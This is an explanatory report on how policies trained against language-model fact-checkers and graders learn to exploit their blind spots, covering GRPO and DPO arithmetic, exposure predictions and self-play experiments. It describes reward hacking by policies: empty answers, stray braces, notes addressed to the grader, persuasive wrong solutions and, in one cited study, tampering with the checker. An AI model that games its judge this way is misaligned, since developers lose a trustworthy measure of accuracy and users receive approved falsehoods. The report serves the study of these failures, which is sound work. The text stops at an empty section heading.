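# Policy models exploiting the blind spots of language-model fact-checkers

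## How a language model's verdict on truth becomes a training signal

Developers can train a language model to be factual by having a language model judge whether its answers are true and rewarding the answers that pass. The policy is the model being trained. The judge is the model whose verdict serves as the reward, and it may be a separate model or the policy itself under a different prompt. Training makes accepted answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Truth affects the reward only through the verdict, so when the judge accepts a falsehood, training rewards it just as it would a fact. Occasional errors may do little harm, but a blind spot, a kind of claim on which the judge is systematically wrong, is a larger worry because a policy that writes tens of thousands of answers in training has many chances to come across it.

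### Why a model does the checking

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check an answer by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running the code. Neither check works for open factual questions, because nobody can write down every acceptable answer beforehand. A lawyer's biography, for example, may contain dozens of statements, in any order and any wording. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, that no reliable method exists for verifying such answers automatically, and that human checking is slow and expensive.

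The time needed for verdicts adds up quickly because training uses so many. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a small experiment by industry standards, which trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short trivia questions and called the judge up to 30,720 times per run. A person who took one minute per answer would need more than 500 hours to judge that many.

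AI companies already rely on models for this kind of checking when they evaluate their products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language-model grader with web access counted the major and minor factual errors in GPT-5's responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had, so the 25% disagreement rate is not simply the grader's error rate. For two public sets of open-ended questions, OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in each response, then look them up in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure.

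The system card presents these graders as measuring instruments. Chen and colleagues used a model-run claim checker as the reward itself, which makes the checker's mistakes matter more. A checker that misjudges some claims can still rank two finished models correctly if its mistakes affect both about equally. But when it supplies the reward, its mistakes influence what the next version of the policy writes.

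### What the judge sees

A reference-free judge is given only the question and the proposed answer. Yue and Vance's prompt asks the judge whether the answer to a trivia question is correct and requires a one-word reply, yes or no. They then compare the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" with a threshold. At the obvious threshold of 0.5, one of their judges, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. Raising the threshold rejects more false answers but also more true ones. At any threshold, the judge can rely only on its own memory, so if it could not have answered the question itself, it can do little more than assess whether the answer looks right.

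A reference-guided judge is also given the correct answer in its prompt, so it only has to compare two pieces of text and doesn't need to know the fact itself. A string-matching program can attempt the same comparison, but it can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. On one of Yue and Vance's three question sets, string matching rejected 37–39% of the answers that a stronger model, also given the reference, counted as right. A reference-guided judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it can be used only where somebody already has the answer.

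A retrieval-based verifier looks for evidence. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, describe how VeriScore, a widely used verifier of this type, works:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts short claims that an outside source could confirm. It leaves out opinions, advice and hypotheticals, which therefore never receive a score.
2. Each claim becomes a Google search, and the results become the evidence for that claim.
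3. A language model reads the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

The answer's factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims extracted. An average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, and checking it takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and roughly 100 seconds. That is tolerable for an evaluation but too slow for training, so both teams looked for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues ran the steps in parallel on many copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and label all the claims in one pass. Its scores tracked VeriScore's closely (a correlation of 0.80 across answers), but when it worked from evidence gathered sentence by sentence, it gave 17.6% of the claims a different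 label and missed another 15%. A policy trained on this faster version would be scored with the smaller model's mistakes as well as VeriScore's.

Even with retrieval, a language model decides what counts as a claim and whether a passage supports it, and the model can read only what the search returns.

### From a verdict to a changed model

The most common method in the recent experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the judge scores each one. To calculate an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every word in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every word in answers with a negative one, with limits on the size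 of each update.

Under the formula that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives for groups of eight answers, an answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts. If the judge accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The calculation doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer is true, so a lone false positive gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer. GRPO also trains only on answers the policy writes. If the policy never produces a peculiar claim that the judge would wrongly accept, training cannot reinforce that claim.

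Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs. For each question the developer picks one answer that the judge preferred and one that it did not, and training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(accepted) / π₀(accepted)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method penalises departures from the starting model. The loss falls as the policy favours the accepted answer over the rejected one by a wider margin than the starting model did. Chen and colleagues, who used DPO as a baseline, sampled ten answers per question and took the pair with the largest difference in factual precision. They also required the two answers to be similar in length, because answers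 with fewer false statements tend to be shorter and the policy would otherwise have learned to be brief. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used the same model throughout. It wrote the answers, judged them without a reference, and then trained on the resulting pairs of accepted and rejected answers, for two rounds in most experiments and five in the longest.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes N answers, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. The judge's errors still affect the result, because more samples mean more chances that one of them is wrong in a way the judge scores highly. Zhou therefore used best-of-N selection to test whether the problem appears without training. Selected answers can also be used for training. Before their main experiments, Chen and colleagues picked the most precise of ten sampled answers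 to each question and trained the model to imitate it.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Take 100 invented answers, of which 40 are correct and 60 are wrong, and let a judge rule on each.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 30 (false positives) | 30 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

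The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 30 of 60, or 50%. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Zhou's main measure of the problem is the judge-truth gap, which is the share of all answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Here the gap is 66% minus 40%, or 26 percentage points, so the judge's approval rate alone makes the policy look far better than it is.

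Zhou splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share correct × false-negative rate)

With the numbers above, the gap is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26. Even a judge that accepts everything cannot overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, which is 60 points in this example. A small gap can also mislead. If the judge had accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected 10 correct ones, the gap would be zero, but one in six wrong answers would still have earned a reward.

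A judge's false-positive rate depends on the answers it grades, so a rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Suppose that after some training the policy still gets 40 of 100 answers right and the judge still accepts 36 of those, but the 60 wrong answers have become more persuasive and the judge now accepts 54 of them instead of 30. The false-positive rate has risen from 50% to 90%, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy has grown from 26 points to 50, even though the judge has not changed.

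All of these figures depend on someone knowing the correct answers. Model judges are useful in practice because many questions have no answer key, but the cleanest experiments use questions that have one. The researchers withhold the key from the policy, and also from the judge if it is reference-free, and use it only to measure the effect of training. Zhou worked mainly with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Lyu and colleagues also used mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Like Yue and Vance's trivia study, these are preprints on small open models. How far their results apply to long factual prose from much larger systems remains uncertain.

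### How a bad answer gets past the judge

A policy can raise its reward even when the judge makes no mistakes. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the policy answered a question about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes with one sentence about him, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. The judge correctly marked those facts as supported, but the reward counted true claims whether or not they answered the question. The team later added a term for relevance. This report focuses instead on cases where the judge accepts something it should have rejected.

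A judge may mark a false answer correct because of a shared false belief, a falsehood that the policy tends to state and the judge accepts as true. For example, a policy writes that Napoleon was unusually short for his time, and a judge trained on text containing the same legend marks the answer correct. Including the correct answer in the judge's prompt would expose this error, and using a judge with different knowledge might too.

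An unrefutable claim is one that the judge cannot show to be false with the knowledge or evidence it has. For example, a biography of an obscure botanist might include the claim that she spent the winter of 1871 in Trieste. A judge with no false beliefs about the botanist still cannot refute this if nothing in its memory or the documents it retrieves contradicts it. The reward for the claim then depends on whether the system counts unsupported claims as false, leaves them out of the score or accepts them.

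A judge can also approve a response that contains no answer. Lyu and colleagues found that some judges accept a single opening brace, "{", or the words "Thought process:" as the correct solution to a mathematics problem, even when they are given the correct answer. One of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for checking answers, accepted the brace on 63% of 471 problems, although its measured accuracy was 0.979. The weakness varies widely between judges. Another, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted each of the test's 14 empty or irrelevant strings on at most 0.4% of the problems. Better knowledge of the subject would not obviously fix the weakness, because such responses contain no claim to check.

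These errors may affect training differently, because a policy can exploit some of them on more questions than others. The legend about Napoleon helps only on questions about Napoleon, whereas an invented winter abroad would fit into almost any biography, and an opening brace can follow any question. A policy can also memorise a rewarded answer to a single training question, so a pattern counts as a habit only if it appears in answers to questions the policy never trained on. Which of the judge's errors does training turn into habits of the policy?

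## How training finds the answers a judge wrongly accepts

GRPO can train the policy to exploit one of the judge's errors regularly only if the policy sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers the error and the judge accepts that answer more often than the other answers to the same question. Both conditions follow from the arithmetic of a single training step.

### One step against a fallible judge

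Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question and the judge accepts a share q of them. Accepted answers score 1 and rejected answers score 0, so the average score is also q. An accepted answer lies 1 − q above the average and a rejected one lies q below it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives:

advantage of an accepted answer = √( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

advantage of a rejected answer = −√( 7q / 8(1 − q) )

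The factor 7/8 comes from dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) divides by eight, which makes every advantage about 7% larger.

| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
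| 0 or 8 | none | none |

On a hard mathematics question, the policy might make seven honest attempts, all wrong, and write one answer that contains no mathematics. If the judge rejects the seven attempts and accepts the empty answer, the empty answer gets an advantage of 2.47. On an easy question, the judge might accept the same empty answer along with six correct ones, and its advantage would be 0.35, a seventh as large. An accurate judge would have rejected all eight answers to the hard question, and the group would have produced no training signal. The false acceptance creates a signal that favours only the empty answer.

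Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that one GRPO step moves the policy towards the average accepted answer and away from the average rejected one, by an amount proportional to the spread of the scores in the group. In a group of eight, that amount is largest when the judge accepts four answers, and it is the same for one acceptance as for seven. A lone false positive therefore doesn't produce an unusually large update, but it makes up the entire accepted average, whereas one false positive among seven accepted answers makes up a seventh of it.

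When the judge accepts every answer in a group, the group gives no signal because every answer scores exactly the average. Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, based on the rates at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 215,608 mathematics problems. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found that about 65% of 24,998 groups written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model were unanimous. Xin adds that the policy may still change a little on such groups, because many versions of GRPO include a separate penalty for drifting from the starting model.

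A policy can also keep making the same kind of error when nearly all its answers earn the reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier programmed to accept any result close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote. With almost every answer rewarded, the policy had little signal to move from approximate answers to exact ones, and its true accuracy levelled off below what training with an accurate verifier achieved.

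### Errors at random and errors on demand

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe GRPO as a form of natural selection. A kind of answer becomes more common if its average reward is above the group's average, and rarer if it is below. If a judge errs at random, accepting each correct answer with 90% probability and each wrong one with 50%, wrong answers still earn less than average. The theory therefore predicts that they will die out, but more slowly than under a perfect judge. When the team flipped rewards at random in training on Python programming tasks, accuracy rose or fell as predicted, depending on whether the checker accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones.

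A real judge's errors depend on what the answer looks like. If a judge accepts ordinary wrong answers 10% of the time and wrong answers in one peculiar format 80% of the time, its overall false-positive rate can be low while answers in that format score above the group average on every hard question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and found that the type of error was more informative than the error rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse, sometimes from a low initial error rate.

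GRPO reinforces only what the policy writes, so how common a pattern is before training should also affect whether the policy ever exploits it. Egashira and colleagues found evidence for this by programming their verifier to accept any answer that contained a chosen word or phrase. Among phrases that usually accompanied wrong answers, the common ones led to collapse and the rarer ones faded from the policy's writing. The effect on accuracy also depended on the behaviour that came with the phrase. When the verifier rewarded a polite opening word, the policy added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. When the verifier rewarded the name of a programming language, the policy began writing code-like text with arbitrary results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

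### Predicting the first exploit

Egashira and colleagues invented the verifier's errors. Lyu and colleagues instead took real language-model judges with the errors they already had, and controlled how often the policy produced the answers that triggered them. Their prediction rests on one product:

exposure = share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

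Each training step in Lyu and colleagues' experiments used 32 questions with eight answers each, for a total of 256 answers. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded answers showing it that can be expected per step at the start of training. It is calculated by multiplying the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern by the judge's acceptance rate for those answers, then by 256. In one run, 2.1% of the starting policy's answers showed a certain pattern and the judge accepted 61% of them, so the pattern's exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but only 0.6% of the answers showed it, so its exposure was 1.35. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the policy would exploit the first pattern first, which it began to do at step 60.

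The patterns are the 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer mentioned earlier. Thirteen of them come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics verifiers. They include stray symbols, unfinished openings, random characters, bare assertions that the answer is correct, and instructions to the grader. The team measured each judge's false-positive rates by submitting a standard example of each pattern.

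The policy almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any pattern. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times below the exposure of any pattern that the policy later exploited first. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated these doses so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. This let them test the same judge on the same pattern at three frequencies, separating the effect of frequency from the effect of the judge's weakness.

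The team then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each. It trained all three starting policies against each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. Nine more runs trained the three policies on hard problems against three other judges, which the team had reserved to test whether the result would transfer. The last three runs were controls with an unseeded policy. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether answers were actually correct. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 problems from outside its training set, twice each. For each pattern, the team measured the share of these answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and still passed the judge. It counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

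The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's false-positive rate and its initial frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest initial frequency in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

Across all the patterns in the 24 core runs, ranking by exposure placed an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ranking by false-positive rate alone. The false-positive rate is therefore a good guide to which patterns are dangerous, and exposure helps most in predicting which of them the policy will exploit first.

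The judge's overall accuracy didn't predict whether a policy would exploit it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* had reported that a policy exploited a verifier fine-tuned to check mathematics but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues saw the same ordering, with policies exploiting the fine-tuned verifier in all three hard runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned verifier more often accepted the patterns that mattered for exploitation, and testing on ordinary answers doesn't reveal that weakness.

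Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs. Above that level, doubling the exposure about halved the time to takeoff, from around step 140 at an exposure of 2 to around step 70 at an exposure of 4. This would be expected if a pattern must be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before it takes off. The exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by that point.

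### Predictions recorded in advance

The 12 successes are not fully independent, because all 12 runs began from the same three policies. Ten more runs, for which the team recorded forecasts before training, make the result more convincing.

In four of these, the researchers repeated an earlier run but rejected one pattern by rule, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern the policy exploited in three of the four, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern exploited in the earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and then the policy exploited another. The one failed forecast shows a gap in the formula, which counts rewards but doesn't compare a pattern's acceptance rate with the overall rate. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it was already accepting 26% of the policy's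 answers overall, so the pattern did only slightly better than average and never spread.

For the other six runs, the team prepared new policies with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern while either frequency or the false-positive rate, taken alone, predicted the other. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs. Exploitation began within the forecast window each time, but always before its midpoint. Across these runs and the original 12, counting each starting policy once, exposure was right for all nine policies, frequency for four and the false-positive rate for two.

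### Why nothing happened on easy questions

The hard problems were ones that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones were those it had solved five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems and none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on the easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4, well above the level at which other patterns spread.

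The group calculation accounts for this. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Rejected exploits also count, so a pattern that passes 61% of the time does far better than average where the judge accepts 20% of answers, but slightly worse than average where it accepts 65%. Training would therefore gradually remove that pattern on easy questions. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for the judge's overall acceptance rate, the share of correctly ordered patterns rose from 97.4% to 99.3%, mostly because inactive patterns on easy problems ranked lower under the adjusted score.

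Dividing by the standard deviation is only part of the cause. Lyu and colleagues calculate that in variants of GRPO that omit this step, an accepted exploit would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easier ones. One weakness of the experiment is that the two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty, and the team did not train on sets from a single source.

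This implies that in factual training, a false acceptance counts most on questions where the policy rarely earns a reward for a correct answer.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it loses its predictive power once training has changed that policy. In six runs, a second pattern became much more frequent after the first had. Each time, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, even when the second pattern's initial exposure was below 1.92.

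One judge accepted a first pattern 69% of the time and a second 86% of the time. Both rates were far above the judge's initial acceptance rate of about 22% for all answers, and the first pattern spread sooner because the policy wrote it about four times as often. As the first pattern filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%. The first pattern then had almost no advantage over the average, while the second was still accepted more often. By step 300 the second had replaced the first in both runs with this judge.

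The second pattern can take over only if the policy keeps producing it occasionally. In a run with another judge, the policy had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, and the first pattern was not replaced. Over a long run, then, a pattern's false-positive rate matters more and its starting frequency matters less, as long as the policy never stops producing it.

### How far the study reaches

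All seven judges were reference-guided, so the results may not carry over to reference-free ones. The study covers one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 patterns that the researchers already knew how to detect. A larger policy might find other patterns.

The planted examples are the more serious limitation. They made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, and in the three control runs the unseeded policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a strong effect on later reinforcement learning when only 1.2% of about 15,600 fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking. In that task, the policy could tamper with the program that checked it. Gupta and Joshi note, however, that only two of the six models prepared this way began reward hacking.

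They also describe exploitation without planting. Against one judge that accepted generic opening phrases, 94% of a policy's outputs became such phrases. Against another, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps. The controls therefore show only that this policy rarely found these patterns in the time allowed, not that unseeded policies are safe.

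Lyu and colleagues tested how training selects among answers that a policy already produces. They did not test whether a policy learns false beliefs, since none of their patterns makes a claim about the world. If a policy already tends to state a falsehood that the judge already accepts, that falsehood would have high exposure on the question it answers without being planted.

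## Experiments in which the judge's approval rose and accuracy did not

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the answers that fooled their judges because the policy hardly ever wrote them. Ordinary wrong answers don't have to be planted, since a small model gives them to many questions and a judge accepts some of them from the start. In 2026, two researchers trained policies on a judge's approval of such answers, checked the results against an answer key, and found that approval rose but accuracy did not. Another researcher found the same thing by accident.

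### A model trained on its own verdicts

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was both the policy and the judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions, then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key. The grading prompt included an instruction to solve the problem independently first. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, with at most 96 updates per round.

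After two rounds of this self-play, Zhou tested the model on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and compared the final number in each answer with the hidden key.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short structured record with a final answer and a brief trace. The policy got 20.9% of the test questions right. With reasoning on, the same model got 83.6% right on a modified version of the questions. The restrictions produced many wrong answers on a task where correctness is easy to check, so the low accuracy is weak evidence of what Qwen3-4B can normally do.

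Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers. Afterwards it accepted 93.8%, while accuracy was 20.2%, both averaged over three runs. A developer who saw only the verdicts would have concluded that the model had become very good at arithmetic. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was already 50.7 percentage points before training, and self-play widened it by about 23 points, to 73.5. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change detectably.

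Because one model did both jobs, training might have made it a more lenient judge. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained model grade answers to 128 of the test questions, written before and after training. Its false-positive rate was 65% on the earlier answers and 89% on the later ones, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The answers themselves had therefore become more likely to pass. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those that passed before, so added length does not explain the increase.

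To separate the effect of the judge from the effect of DPO, Zhou ran a control experiment with the same data and algorithm but chose the preferred answers by exact match with the answer key. Training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Training on exact matches raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap by less than one point. The small gain under a perfect reward suggests that the policy had little to learn from this short training in any case. The judge's reward still changed the policy considerably, but only in ways that raised the judge's approval.

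### Where the gap comes from

The earlier formula for the judge-truth gap comes from subtracting accuracy from acceptance. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, the judge accepts a share a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, and subtracting a leaves:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, Zhou's judge had a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of 0.036. With an accuracy of 0.209, the formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which equals the measured gap. After training, the published error rates are 0.906 and 0.035. With an accuracy of 0.202, the formula gives 0.716, slightly below the reported 0.735, because the error rates come from one run, which Zhou describes as the most conservative, while 0.735 is an average over three. The formula is an identity, so the agreement shows only that the published figures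 are consistent.

Because the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − a, its ceiling for this policy was 79.1 points, and self-play brought it to 93% of that. The ceiling falls as the policy gets more questions right:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Judge's false-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
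| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

With reasoning on, the gap was under nine points, but the judge still accepted more than half of the remaining wrong answers. The ceiling limits how far approval can overstate overall accuracy, but it does not ensure that the judge will reject any particular wrong answer. This row also comes from a single run.

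TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was the only factual test among Zhou's training experiments. The judge's approval rate was slightly below the policy's accuracy because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. But the policy answered 89.3% of the questions correctly before training, so even a judge that accepted every answer could have overstated accuracy by only 10.7 points. The result is therefore reassuring only about facts that a policy mostly knows.

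Zhou proposes a warning score that a developer can calculate before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. This is the exposure formula with all wrong answers treated as one pattern. The score correctly ranked the severity of the problem across Zhou's settings, including a weaker effect when Llama-3.1-8B was both policy and judge. Llama initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B. Model size offered less protection, as Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all ended with gaps between 53 and 64 points when reasoning was suppressed.

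### A second model family, and selection without training

Zhou repeated the procedure five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and tested each run on 256 questions. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the gap between the two widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63. In the other two, neither the acceptance rate nor the false-positive rate rose. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so training against a lenient judge can produce this result but does not always do so, and a single run without it is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

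Unlike in the Qwen runs, answers in the affected Gemma runs grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Similar gains in approval can therefore come with different changes in the writing.

Best-of-N selection also raised the judge's approval far more than accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, this time with reasoning on, and judged them itself. Hidden unit tests showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 points above the true success rate. Choosing the judge's favourite of the 16 widened that gap to 59 points but raised the share of chosen programs that worked only from 27% to 29%.

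If a judge accepted each wrong program independently with probability f, the chance that it would accept at least one of k wrong programs would be 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f at 45%, close to the false-positive rate Zhou measured on this task, that chance exceeds 99.9% for 16 programs. The judge approved only about 88% of the chosen programs because its verdicts on programs for the same problem are not independent.

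The coding result shows that the effect doesn't depend on DPO or on suppressed reasoning, although the model in that experiment was still wrong most of the time. On 30 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem, Ministral-3-8B reached a gap of 35 points. That figure is less reliable because about a third of the attempts had no readable final answer.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

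In Zhou's training experiments, the policy graded its own work. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, instead used GRPO to train two policies against separate judges with fixed weights. The policies also wrote out their solutions step by step. They were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that Wang first fine-tuned on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. They began at 33% and 61% accuracy on 200 held-out problems.

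Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, four of them to both policies and four to only one. That made 12 pairings, with two to four runs each. A judge saw the problem and the solution but no key, and the reward was a score between 0 and 1 based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The three Qwen2.5 judges, each of which trained both policies, show the pattern:

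| Source of the reward | Policy | Judge's acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
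| Answer key | 0.5B | no judge | 33% → 32% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | no judge | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any check in any of the 12 pairings, and with 200 problems the standard error is about 3.5 points. Accuracy fell under the weaker judges, which had not happened in Zhou's experiments. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, which accepted 62% of the 0.5B policy's answers at the start and all of them by step 150, when only 2% were correct.

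The last two rows of the table come from a control in which Wang rewarded correct answers directly. On a larger set of 500 held-out problems, this raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the training recipe could improve this policy's accuracy, although the judges' rewards had not. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its flat accuracy under the strongest judge is not evidence against that judge. However, its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges but not when the answer key supplied the reward, which is evidence against those judges. The control had only two runs per policy.

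Wang also found that accuracy in the training logs can overstate how much a policy has learned, even when the developer has the answer key. During training the policy samples each word at random according to its probability, while on the held-out test it always takes the most probable next word. The 0.5B policy began with 22% accuracy on sampled answers and 33% on the test. Under the 7B judge, the accuracy of its sampled answers during training rose to 47%. On the held-out problems, however, 50 steps of training raised sampled accuracy by about 15 points and test accuracy by less than 3, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Training had mostly concentrated the samples on answers that the policy already favoured. Rewarding correct answers had the same effect in the first 50 steps, so this early rise doesn't indicate whether the policy was exploiting the judge.

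### What the judges accepted

One accepted answer was to a problem about three children who drew pictures. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the sum is 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82, well above the acceptance threshold.

Faulty plans were a more common error than arithmetic slips of this kind. Among 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, 127 first went wrong through a faulty plan, such as a missing step, 54 through a miscalculation and 28 through a misread quantity. Five were actually correct. In a separate sample of 300, 17 were correct answers that the checking program had misread. Twelve of those came from the pairing of the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, so the figures slightly overstate that judge's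 weakness. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments, classified the errors and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking all the numbers and reading the sampled answers.

### Does a better judge help?

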